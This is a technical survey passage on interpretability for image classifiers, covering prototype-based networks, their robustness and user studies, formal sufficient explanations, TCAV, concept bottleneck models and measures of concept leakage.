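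| Model | Similarity lost | Accuracy | Similarity lost, retrained | Accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% → 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9% → 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6% → 81.5% |

Changing pixels that ProtoPNet's explanation left out reduced its strongest similarity by almost a quarter. The edits were meant to do damage, so an ordinary change of background would probably matter less. The retraining worked well for three of the models without reducing their accuracy on unedited photographs, though the extra penalty made training about 40% slower.

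It helped ProtoPool least. ProtoPool was already designed to keep prototypes off the background. Its score for a prototype is the highest similarity in the image minus the average similarity across the image, so a prototype that matches everything a little gets a low score. Even so, ProtoPool's boxes moved further under the edits than those of any other model.

### What crowd workers saw in the matches

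Davoodi and colleagues ran three experiments on whether people see the likeness between a prototype and the part of an image matched to it, using workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and images of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. They tested six prototype models and ACE, which groups similar image segments but does not classify images. Bounding boxes often covered more of the image than the network had responded to, so they outlined the most active part of the similarity map instead.

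In the first experiment, workers looked at pairs of prototypes from different models and chose the better one, both or neither. A good prototype had to mark a relevant, identifying part of the animal or car and nothing else. In the second, workers judged whether the prototypes that mattered most to each classification showed the same thing as the regions they matched in new images. In the third, workers saw the ten strongest matches for an image, each with a confidence score and the number of its class, and guessed which class the model had predicted.

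| Model | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Workers accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but saw a similarity in fewer than half of its matches, and no other model did better. A recognisable prototype is therefore weak evidence that its matches will make sense. The workers had all passed a qualifying test and made 1,984 comparisons. Their judgements agree with the findings of HIVE, an earlier user study of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

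Workers' high scores for guessing the model's prediction are weaker evidence of understanding. Since every match came with a class number and a confidence score, workers could have added up the confidence scores for each class without looking at the pictures. They did badly with ProtoPool because its classes share prototypes, so each match came with three class numbers. Workers also never had to judge whether a prediction was right.

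The researchers had already excluded every image for which the model's prediction would have changed if it had used only the ten strongest matches. On CUB, ProtoPool kept only 12% of its predictions when limited to ten prototypes, and 39% when limited to 100 of its 202. ProtoPNet kept most of its predictions with ten.

### How many matches guarantee a prediction

A short list of matches can leave out something that would have changed the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented classifier for two kinds of penguin that has five prototypes and calculates class scores as ProtoPNet does.

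| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The royal penguin scores 115 and the emperor 47, so the classifier predicts royal. An explanation that showed only the strongest match would show the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8. Suppose another photograph has similarities of 6 and 7 for the two emperor prototypes and the same similarities for the rest. The classifier would then predict emperor, by 137 to 115, but the explanation would still show the royal's beak, because 8 is still the highest similarity.

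An abductive latent explanation is a set of matches that rules this out: any image with the same matches must receive the same prediction. The simplest way to compute one is to list the matches from strongest to weakest and stop as soon as the prediction is certain. At each step, the listed similarities are known, and every unlisted one must lie between zero and the weakest on the list. For the predicted class $c$ and a rival $k$, the rival's lead is

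$$s_k - s_c = \sum_j (w_{kj} - w_{cj})\, g_j.$$

For each rival class, the software computes the worst case by setting the unlisted matches that favour the rival to the highest value allowed and the other unlisted matches to zero. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the list is sufficient. Otherwise the software adds the next match to the list.

For the first penguin, the beak match alone does not guarantee the prediction, because three unlisted prototypes that favour the emperor could each have a similarity as high as 8. The next match is the emperor's neck patch, with a similarity of 3. Once it is listed, no unlisted similarity can exceed 3, so even in the worst case the royal penguin scores 95 and the emperor 81, and the two matches together guarantee the prediction. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but it belongs in the explanation because it sets this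 limit.

Soria and colleagues also use the geometry of the latent space. If a patch lies at a known distance from one prototype, and the distance between two prototypes is known, the triangle inequality limits how far the patch can be from the second prototype:

$$|d(z, p_j) - d(p_j, p_i)| \le d(z, p_i) \le d(z, p_j) + d(p_j, p_i)$$

A tighter variant treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype and encloses the spheres' intersection in a smaller sphere. These methods count patch-prototype pairs. After finding a sufficient set of pairs, the software removes any that are unnecessary.

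For real ProtoPNets, sufficient lists of matches are usually long. When matches were added from the strongest down, a sufficient list had an average of 8.8 matches for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars, 77.7 for pets and 239.3 for CUB birds. On CUB, the triangle method needed an average of 671 pairs for correct predictions. For incorrect predictions it needed all 98,000, so it did not shorten the explanation at all.

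The length of the list depends heavily on the model's design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the calculation to other architectures. On CUB, the average list had 314 matches for a ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's lists are shorter because it has few connections between prototypes and classes and no negative weights, so fewer unlisted matches can change the result. List length also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 38 for PIP-Net and 156 for TesNet, so some photographs need far longer lists than the average.

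ProtoPNet's top ten matches can be a fair summary of why it chose a species, but they rarely prove that the rest of the evidence could not have changed the result. The 2025 paper goes too far in concluding that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations, which list a fixed number of top matches, are misleading. Its calculation allows every combination of similarities within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. ProtoPNet's top ten usually passed Davoodi and colleagues' easier test, which removed the weaker prototypes instead of assuming the worst possible similarities for them.

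A long sufficient list might be a sign that the prediction is wrong. On CUB, the lists averaged 217 matches for correct predictions and 352 for incorrect ones, and on cars they averaged 12 and 141. But a narrow lead over the second-placed class also makes the list longer, so an overseer may learn little more from its length than from the model's ordinary class probabilities.

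## How a concept-based classifier works

A concept-based explanation gives scores for named concepts, such as "striped chest". If that score really measures stripes on the chest, the explanation is easier to read than a prototype match, which leaves the viewer to work out what two image patches have in common. Researchers obtain concept scores either by testing a trained network for a concept it was not taught, or by building a network that has to predict the class from such scores.

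### Testing a finished network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known test, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the values at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of values. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search were enough to learn the vector.

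The next step measures how the zebra score $h$ would change if the layer's values $f(x)$ moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of the photographs.

Any set of pictures yields a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discards a concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of a widely used network, this check removed the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

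Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew how much the picture itself mattered. They trained the networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were right. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely. Fifty crowd workers who saw heatmaps from the same experiment correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

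TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept but gives users no way to change that sensitivity. In one network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the "mild" grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the network often rated mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to tell the model to give aneurysms less importance for mild cases.

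### Predicting the class through concepts

Koh and colleagues write their concept bottleneck model as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ concept values $\hat{c}$ and $f$ turns those values into a prediction. A developer can make such a model from an ordinary network by resizing a layer to one unit per concept and adding a loss that compares each unit's output with its concept label. Training requires concept labels and a class label for every image, but the trained model can classify new images without them.

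Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two functions. Write $L_Y$ for the class loss, $L_{C_j}$ for the loss on concept $j$, and $c^{(i)}$ and $y^{(i)}$ for the true labels of training image $i$. Independent training fits each function separately:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

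Here $f$ learns from true concept labels, although in use it will receive imperfect predictions. Sequential training fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way and then trains $f$ on its predictions, so that $f$ can learn to discount a concept that $\hat{g}$ predicts badly:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big)$$

Joint training fits both at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

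The weight $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count relative to class errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose units are named after concepts but not trained to match them. The model approaches the sequential one as $\lambda$ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best class accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high, which was 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds. At 0.01, the knee model's concept values matched their labels so poorly that replacing them with the true values made its grades slightly worse.

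People labelled the concepts in both datasets. The knee dataset has 36,369 entries from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Radiologists rated each x-ray on ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the model predicts the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird dataset, CUB, has 112 species-level attributes.

In the table, knee errors are root mean square errors, a kind of average distance from the true value. The concept errors for the ordinary network come from linear classifiers trained to predict the concepts from its layers, much as in TCAV.

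| Training | Species error | Bird concept error | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on knee X-rays, where the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On bird photographs, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists use the knee concepts themselves to grade arthritis. Concept errors are low, but a 3.4% error rate across 112 bird attributes still means about four mistakes per photograph.

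Concepts can also make a classifier less dependent on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of scene for training and shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network then got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, and the joint model 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "striped wing" is not tied to a single background. Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to have this effect.

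### A score from three concepts

Suppose a toy bottleneck model uses three concepts to tell two species apart, and $f$ is a single layer of weights. The photograph shows a song sparrow, which has a striped chest, but the model misses the stripes because the light is poor. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for clay-coloured sparrow | Weight for song sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
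| Cone-shaped beak | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Striped wing | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| Striped chest | 0.1 | −3 | 3 |

The class scores are weighted sums of the concept values:

$$s_{\text{clay}} = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 3.0$$

$$s_{\text{song}} = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 2.0$$

Softmax gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of 73%, so the model names the wrong species. The table shows that the error comes from the wing and chest. The wing favours the clay-coloured sparrow by 1.6 points, while the chest, which should have outweighed it, favours the song sparrow by only 0.6. The beak adds 0.9 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the result.

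The bird models of Koh and colleagues also use a single layer of weights for $f$, but the sequential and joint versions pass it raw scores instead of values between 0 and 1. Training a joint model to pass probabilities, as in the toy example, raised the error from 19.9% to 22.4%. For the knees, $f$ is a small three-layer network, so the concepts do not make separate contributions that a reader can add up. The explanation lists the concept values but gives no simple account of how they produced the grade.

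### Vectors in place of single scores

A short list of scores is a narrow channel. If the list omits whatever distinguishes two classes, $f$ has nothing to tell them apart by. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widen the channel by representing each concept with a vector of, for example, 16 numbers. For every photograph the network computes two vectors per concept, $c^+$ for "present" and $c^-$ for "absent". It estimates the probability $p$ that the concept is present and mixes the two vectors accordingly:

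$$\hat{c} = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$$

The class layer takes the concatenated mixed vectors of all concepts as input. Training minimises a class loss plus a weighted concept loss, as in a joint bottleneck, so it still requires human concept labels.

The gain is largest when the concept labels are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to build a task with 256 classes and only six labelled concepts. Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 classes, yet the embedding model was about 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

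The vectors must therefore carry more information than the six answers, which is also a drawback because the explanation displays only $p$. Two photographs can both have 0.1 for "striped chest" and still give the class layer different vectors, because the network computes $c^+$ and $c^-$ separately for each image. The vectors for "has white wings" lay close together for birds of the same species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues interpret this as a richer representation of the concept, but it also means that a vector labelled "white wings" contains information about the species, which is a form of leakage.

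### Concepts without new labels

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid the expense of labelling every training image with concepts by adding a bottleneck to a trained network. They learn concept activation vectors, as in TCAV, from a different dataset that people have already labelled with concepts. The original network stays unchanged. The model scores the network's latent vector for an image along each concept vector, and a new last layer predicts the class from those scores.

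A vision-language model such as CLIP can also produce the concept vectors from text. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions to place both in one latent space, so a photograph of a striped bird should lie near the words "striped bird". The score for a concept is then the similarity between the image's vector and the vector of the concept's name.

*Label-free* models do without human concept labels. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes four steps. First, the language model GPT-3 lists concepts for each class name, and software filters the list. The software then computes the network's latent vectors for the training images and CLIP's similarity between every image and every concept. Next, it learns a matrix $W_c$ that turns the latent vectors into scores resembling CLIP's. Finally, it fits a sparse class layer, $W_F$, on those scores. *Language in a Bottle* (2022)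 describes a similar method that selects a subset of GPT-3's suggestions and feeds CLIP's similarities directly into the class layer.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) reverses the order, first finding recurring components of CLIP's latent vectors and then labeling each one from a list of the 20,000 most frequent English words. In the published examples, the pictures that activated "asleep" showed sleeping animals of several species and came from four datasets that were not used to find the components. These examples are encouraging, but they do not show how many of the names fit.

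Label-free methods let a developer quickly build a bottleneck for thousands of classes, but no person checks that a photograph with a high score for "striped chest" shows a striped chest.

### Random words and Roman law

A bottleneck can be accurate even when its concept names are meaningless. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) reports an experiment that replaced GPT-3's bird attributes with random phrases of one to five English words. On CUB, 512 random phrases gave the same accuracy as 512 real attributes. With 64, the random phrases did much worse, so a short list is a better test of whether meaning matters.

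Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used strings of random letters and words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Their bottlenecks still scored above 85% on a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The reason is simple algebra. If both stages are linear, the class scores are

$$W_F\,(W_c\,f(x)) = (W_F W_c)\,f(x) = W f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is now the latent vector of the underlying network. Two matrices in a row amount to one, and with enough concepts their product can equal the matrix of an ordinary classifier, whatever the names in the middle. The concept scores may still be right, but the accuracy would be the same if they were wrong.

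Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step before the concept scores so that the matrices no longer merge. Using random strings in place of the concept names then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy is therefore more informative about the list as a whole, but it still does not show whether any particular name is right.

They also propose checking a concept list before training, by measuring how evenly a vision-language model spreads its response over the 100 strongest concepts for each image. The measure is entropy, which has a maximum of 4.61 here and is lower when a few concepts stand out. On the ImageNet subset, GPT-3's concepts scored 3.66 and the Roman law concepts 4.50. On CUB the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human-made bird attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. This may be because vision-language models are poor at the fine details of birds, or because a bird has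 many of the listed attributes at once, and entropy cannot distinguish the two.

### Checking the names against known concepts

A direct test requires images whose concepts are known. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used computer-generated objects with known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They trained bottlenecks on concept labels from several sources and tested each with two class layers. The first learned from the bottleneck's own scores. The second applied the correct rule for deriving classes from true concepts, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

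| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Class correct, learned layer | Class correct, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but on abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

DINOv3 is another vision model that can match images with text, and Grounding DINO is an object detector that searches for objects described in text. Every bottleneck classified images almost perfectly with the learned layer, but with the fixed rule, the bottleneck trained on Grounding DINO's labels did little better than guessing among the 36 classes. The detector rarely found the concepts that were present, and its 85% concept accuracy probably reflects how often "absent" is the right answer.

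Random errors did almost no damage, because they average out in training. For each number $f_j(x)$ in the latent vector, machine labels $\tilde{c}$ teach the same concept as true labels $c^*$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\,f_j(x)\big] = 0,$$

that is, if the labelling errors are unrelated to what the network represents. A labeller that reports "boat" whenever it detects water breaks this condition, and the bottleneck learns to call water a boat.

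These vision-language models learned mostly from natural photographs, so they probably do worse on coloured shapes against a white background than they would on birds. However, *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes a related earlier experiment that compared CLIP-based bottlenecks with true concepts. Agreement was very low, in some cases close to zero, while a classifier trained on the true concepts reached about 97%.

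Borrowed human labels can fail too, as the row for abstract patterns shows. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest a check that requires no concept labels for the new task. A developer trains a small classifier to tell the concept images from the task images. The better it separates them, the less the borrowed concepts can be trusted. In their experiments, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the actual concept errors.

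### Designs from 2026

Accuracy on CUB has improved since 2020, from 80.1% for the joint model of Koh and colleagues to 86.7% for the best combination that Tapli and colleagues tried. Recent work has also changed the intermediate representation that connects the image to the class.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove the learned class layer, which is the part that can compensate for meaningless scores. One concept layer scores the photograph, and a second scores the class name on the same concepts. Write $I$ for the photograph's scores and $T_j$ for those of class $j$, with negative values set to zero. The class score is proportional to

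$$\frac{\sum \text{top-}n\,(I \odot T_j)}{\|I\|\,\|T_j\|},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists concept by concept and the sum keeps the $n$ largest products. A striped chest counts towards "song sparrow" only if both the photograph and the name score high on it. When each prediction could use only five concepts, the model reached 70.5% on ImageNet, against 59.7% for the strongest earlier design, but on CUB it was slightly behind (58.8% and 60.4%).

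A language model chose these concepts and an object detector labelled the images. To test whether the concept names mattered, Shi and colleagues raised the scores of the concepts that the detector had found in each CUB test photograph. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. When they shuffled the names and raised the same number of scores, accuracy fell to 53.5%, so the names were clearly not arbitrary. But for the training images, the detector had searched only for concepts listed for the correct class. If it labelled the test images the same way, the choice of which scores to raise already depended on the correct answer.

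Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address a different fault. Ordinary bottlenecks treat concepts as unrelated, so "dog" can be active while "animal" is not. Hyperbolic space has room for a hierarchy, because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches in a tree does. Each concept there has a cone, wide for general concepts and narrow for specific ones. An image activates a concept if its vector falls inside the cone or close enough to it:

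$$a = \max\left(0,\ \eta - \frac{\phi}{\omega}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the image's angle from the cone's axis, $\omega$ is half the cone's width, and $\eta$ sets how strict the test is. With ten concepts per prediction, this method reached 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 15.5% for a label-free bottleneck on the same underlying network.

The model's active concepts only partly follow the hierarchy. On a dataset of scenes, when a specific concept was active, its parent was also active in 84% of cases at the most lenient setting and 17% at the strictest, compared with 63% and 8% for an ordinary label-free model. A language model supplied the concepts, and a list of active concepts can fit the hierarchy but still describe the image wrongly. Uyterlinde and colleagues also think a hierarchy suits CUB poorly, because its species differ in local details, such as a spotted wing, rather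 than in their place in a hierarchy.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed list of concepts. A vision-language model writes several captions for each photograph, software replaces any class or group names with a neutral term, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. The software identifies concepts afterward by finding phrases whose removal lowers the correct class's score and grouping similar ones. The model scored 76.9% on CUB, about ten points below the best bottleneck model that uses image features.

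The caption model mostly listed colours, shapes and markings, whereas some older methods listed a bird's diet or breeding range, which a photograph can't show. GPT-3.5 rated 92% of the caption model's phrases as fitting the class, compared with 86% for an earlier design. But a phrase can fit the species and still be wrong about the photograph. A captioning model that recognises a song sparrow might mention chest stripes because song sparrows have them, even if the chest is out of view. Deleting the bird's name from the caption would not prevent this.

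## What a concept score carries besides the concept

Suppose clay-coloured sparrows and Brewer's sparrows both have striped wings, and a concept bottleneck model gives "striped wing" a score of 0.6 for every clay-coloured sparrow and 0.8 for every Brewer's sparrow. If a score above 0.5 counts as "present", the model gets the concept right in every photograph. Yet the class layer can tell the two species apart from this score alone. If it gives Brewer's sparrow a lead of $20(\hat{c} - 0.7)$ points, where $\hat{c}$ is the score, the lead is −2 at 0.6 and +2 at 0.8, and softmax gives the right species a probability of 88% in both cases. The explanation lists a striped wing for both birds, but a feature they share can't be the reason for choosing between them.

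The score in this example has leakage: it carries information about the class beyond the concept it is named after. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this with mutual information. $I(a; b)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. If $c_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{c}_i$ its predicted score and $y$ the class, the score leaks when

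$$I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y).$$

If the two species are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about which species a bird is. Every bird has striped wings, so knowing the true concept doesn't reduce that uncertainty, but knowing the score eliminates it. Parisini and colleagues also count the extra information a score carries about other concepts as leakage, which they call interconcept leakage.

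Ordinary training allows a score to carry information besides the concept because it only requires the score to predict the concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a model that must also predict each score from its concept. The sparrow scores would not meet this requirement, since "present" doesn't determine whether the score is 0.6 or 0.8.

### Odd and even from irrelevant concepts

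Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily soft scores leak information beyond the concepts. They removed all the fours and fives from a collection of handwritten digits, then trained a network on the rest to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct answer for both was always no. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. With the true concept values, it could only have guessed, at 50% accuracy, but with the scores it reached 69%.

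The scores carried information about odd and even because they were soft. The class loss could not have added it, since the first network finished training before the odd/even task was introduced. A soft score for "is a four" reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. A one and an eight are both clearly not fours, but they can lie at different distances from that boundary. The "four" score roughly followed the direction in which the images varied most, and position along that direction was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect geometrically, with soft scores projecting the data onto fewer dimensions while preserving some of its structure.

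Meaningless concepts also leaked information, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts. This helps explain why a classifier built on a long list of random words can be accurate.

### Joint training and missing concepts

Joint training encourages leakage, because any useful information in a concept score lowers the class loss. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee x-ray models with one concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, and the predictor with true values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so removing nine of them raised the error by only 0.02 to 0.08.

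The sequential models of Margeloiu and colleagues did at least as well as the predictor with true values on all ten concepts, and up to 0.09 better. This fits the milder leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found, although Margeloiu and colleagues thought sequential training avoided the problem.

When a concept that the task depends on is left unlabelled, the scores for the other concepts can carry information about it. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts and a class that was positive when at least two of them held. They gave the model labels for only two of the concepts. A predictor with the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit for the missing concept did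 not solve this. The unit did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes carried information about the other two.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score. If so, a doctor who reads or changes that score is not working with tumour grade alone.

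They also tested the causes separately. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a class layer too simple for the true relation between concepts and classes increased it in 7 of 9, which is a problem because developers often choose a single layer of weights so that people can read it. Unbounded raw scores leaked more than probabilities. Giving concept errors more weight in joint training reduced leakage but never eliminated it. With too much weight, the model often failed to learn the classes.

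### Whether the score comes from the right part of the bird

A concept score can also be correct for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels that influenced the scores for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. Independent training did not help, although it should prevent the class loss from shaping the scores. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing heatmap methods may be unsuited to concept models, so the maps are only suggestive.

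Such faults are likely in CUB because images of the same species share labels. A network that recognises the species from the bird's head can give the right leg colour even when the legs are out of the picture. The score would be wrong mainly for unusual birds, where a reader needs it most.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, developed tests that do not rely on heatmaps. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines its value. Changes outside this region should leave the score alone. One test searches for the outside change that moves the score most. Another covers the region of an unrelated concept $j'$ with a constant colour and measures

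$$|g_j(M(x, j')) - g_j(x)|,$$

where $g_j$ is the score for concept $j$ and $M(x, j')$ is the covered image. A further test compares images in which the concept has the same true value and records the largest difference in score. That is weaker evidence about location, because an ordinary mistake on one image also produces a large difference.

Raman and colleagues found that many commonly used concept models fail such tests, even on simple data with no shortcut to learn. They treat this as a separate fault from leakage. A "red fruit" score that changes with the bowl is unreliable whether or not it contains extra information about the class.

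### Which concepts, and how many

An explanation also depends on which concepts are chosen and which images define them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier twice, using concepts from two labelled image collections. The explanation for "hockey arena" used grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. They also learned concept activation vectors for 32 concepts, once from each collection. The vectors detected their concepts fairly well, but the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. This matters most for post-hoc bottlenecks that use concept vectors learned elsewhere.

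Many concepts were also harder to recognise than the classes they were meant to explain. On a measure of how well a classifier ranks images, adjusted for rarity, the median score was 65.9% for CUB species and 2.3% for CUB concepts. For scenes, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3% and the concept "bathtub" 11.1%. A network that finds bathrooms more easily than bathtubs probably does not rely on bathtubs to recognise bathrooms. However, the comparison favours the classes, because their scores came from the classifiers under study, while the concept scores came from a simple linear model on top of a network trained on everyday objects.

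Ramaswamy and colleagues then recruited 125 crowd workers to study how many concepts people can handle. Those who received concept explanations marked which concepts they saw in each of ten photographs, and software used their answers to score four possible classes. Another group saw ten example images per class instead.

| Explanation | Concepts present that workers recognised | Model's prediction identified | Median time per photograph |
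|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | not asked | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts. This limit rests mostly on preference: 82% of workers preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8.

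The standard bird models have 112 concepts, so a developer who follows this advice has to drop most of them. But a shorter list is more likely to be incomplete, and an incomplete list encourages leakage, so making the explanation easier to read can make it less faithful.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated shapes, one with ten times as much weight on concept errors as the other. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the true concept values replaced the predicted scores, the more heavily weighted model still classified perfectly, but the other model's accuracy fell to about 33%. Its class layer depended on details of the predicted scores that the true values lacked.

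To measure this directly, they use a concepts-task leakage score (CTL):

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before anyone sees the concept, so the result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 for the striped-wing score. A model's overall score is the average over its concepts. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) is a similar measure for pairs of concepts. It is the information that two scores share minus the information that the two true concepts share, with negative results set to zero. To make pairs comparable, Parisini and colleagues divide each amount by $\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$ before subtracting, where $a$ and $b$ are the two scores or the two true concepts.

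CTL correlated with the accuracy that models lost when they received true concept values. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets and was 0.72 on CUB. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), it was 0.44 on CUB and about zero on skin lesions. OIS measures how well one concept's score predicts another concept, so it does not detect extra information about the class.

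CTL examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that several scores carry only in combination. It also counts finer information about the concept itself as leakage, even when few doctors would object to it. For example, a score that reflects the narrowing of a knee joint more precisely than the radiologist's grade may predict arthritis better than the grade does.

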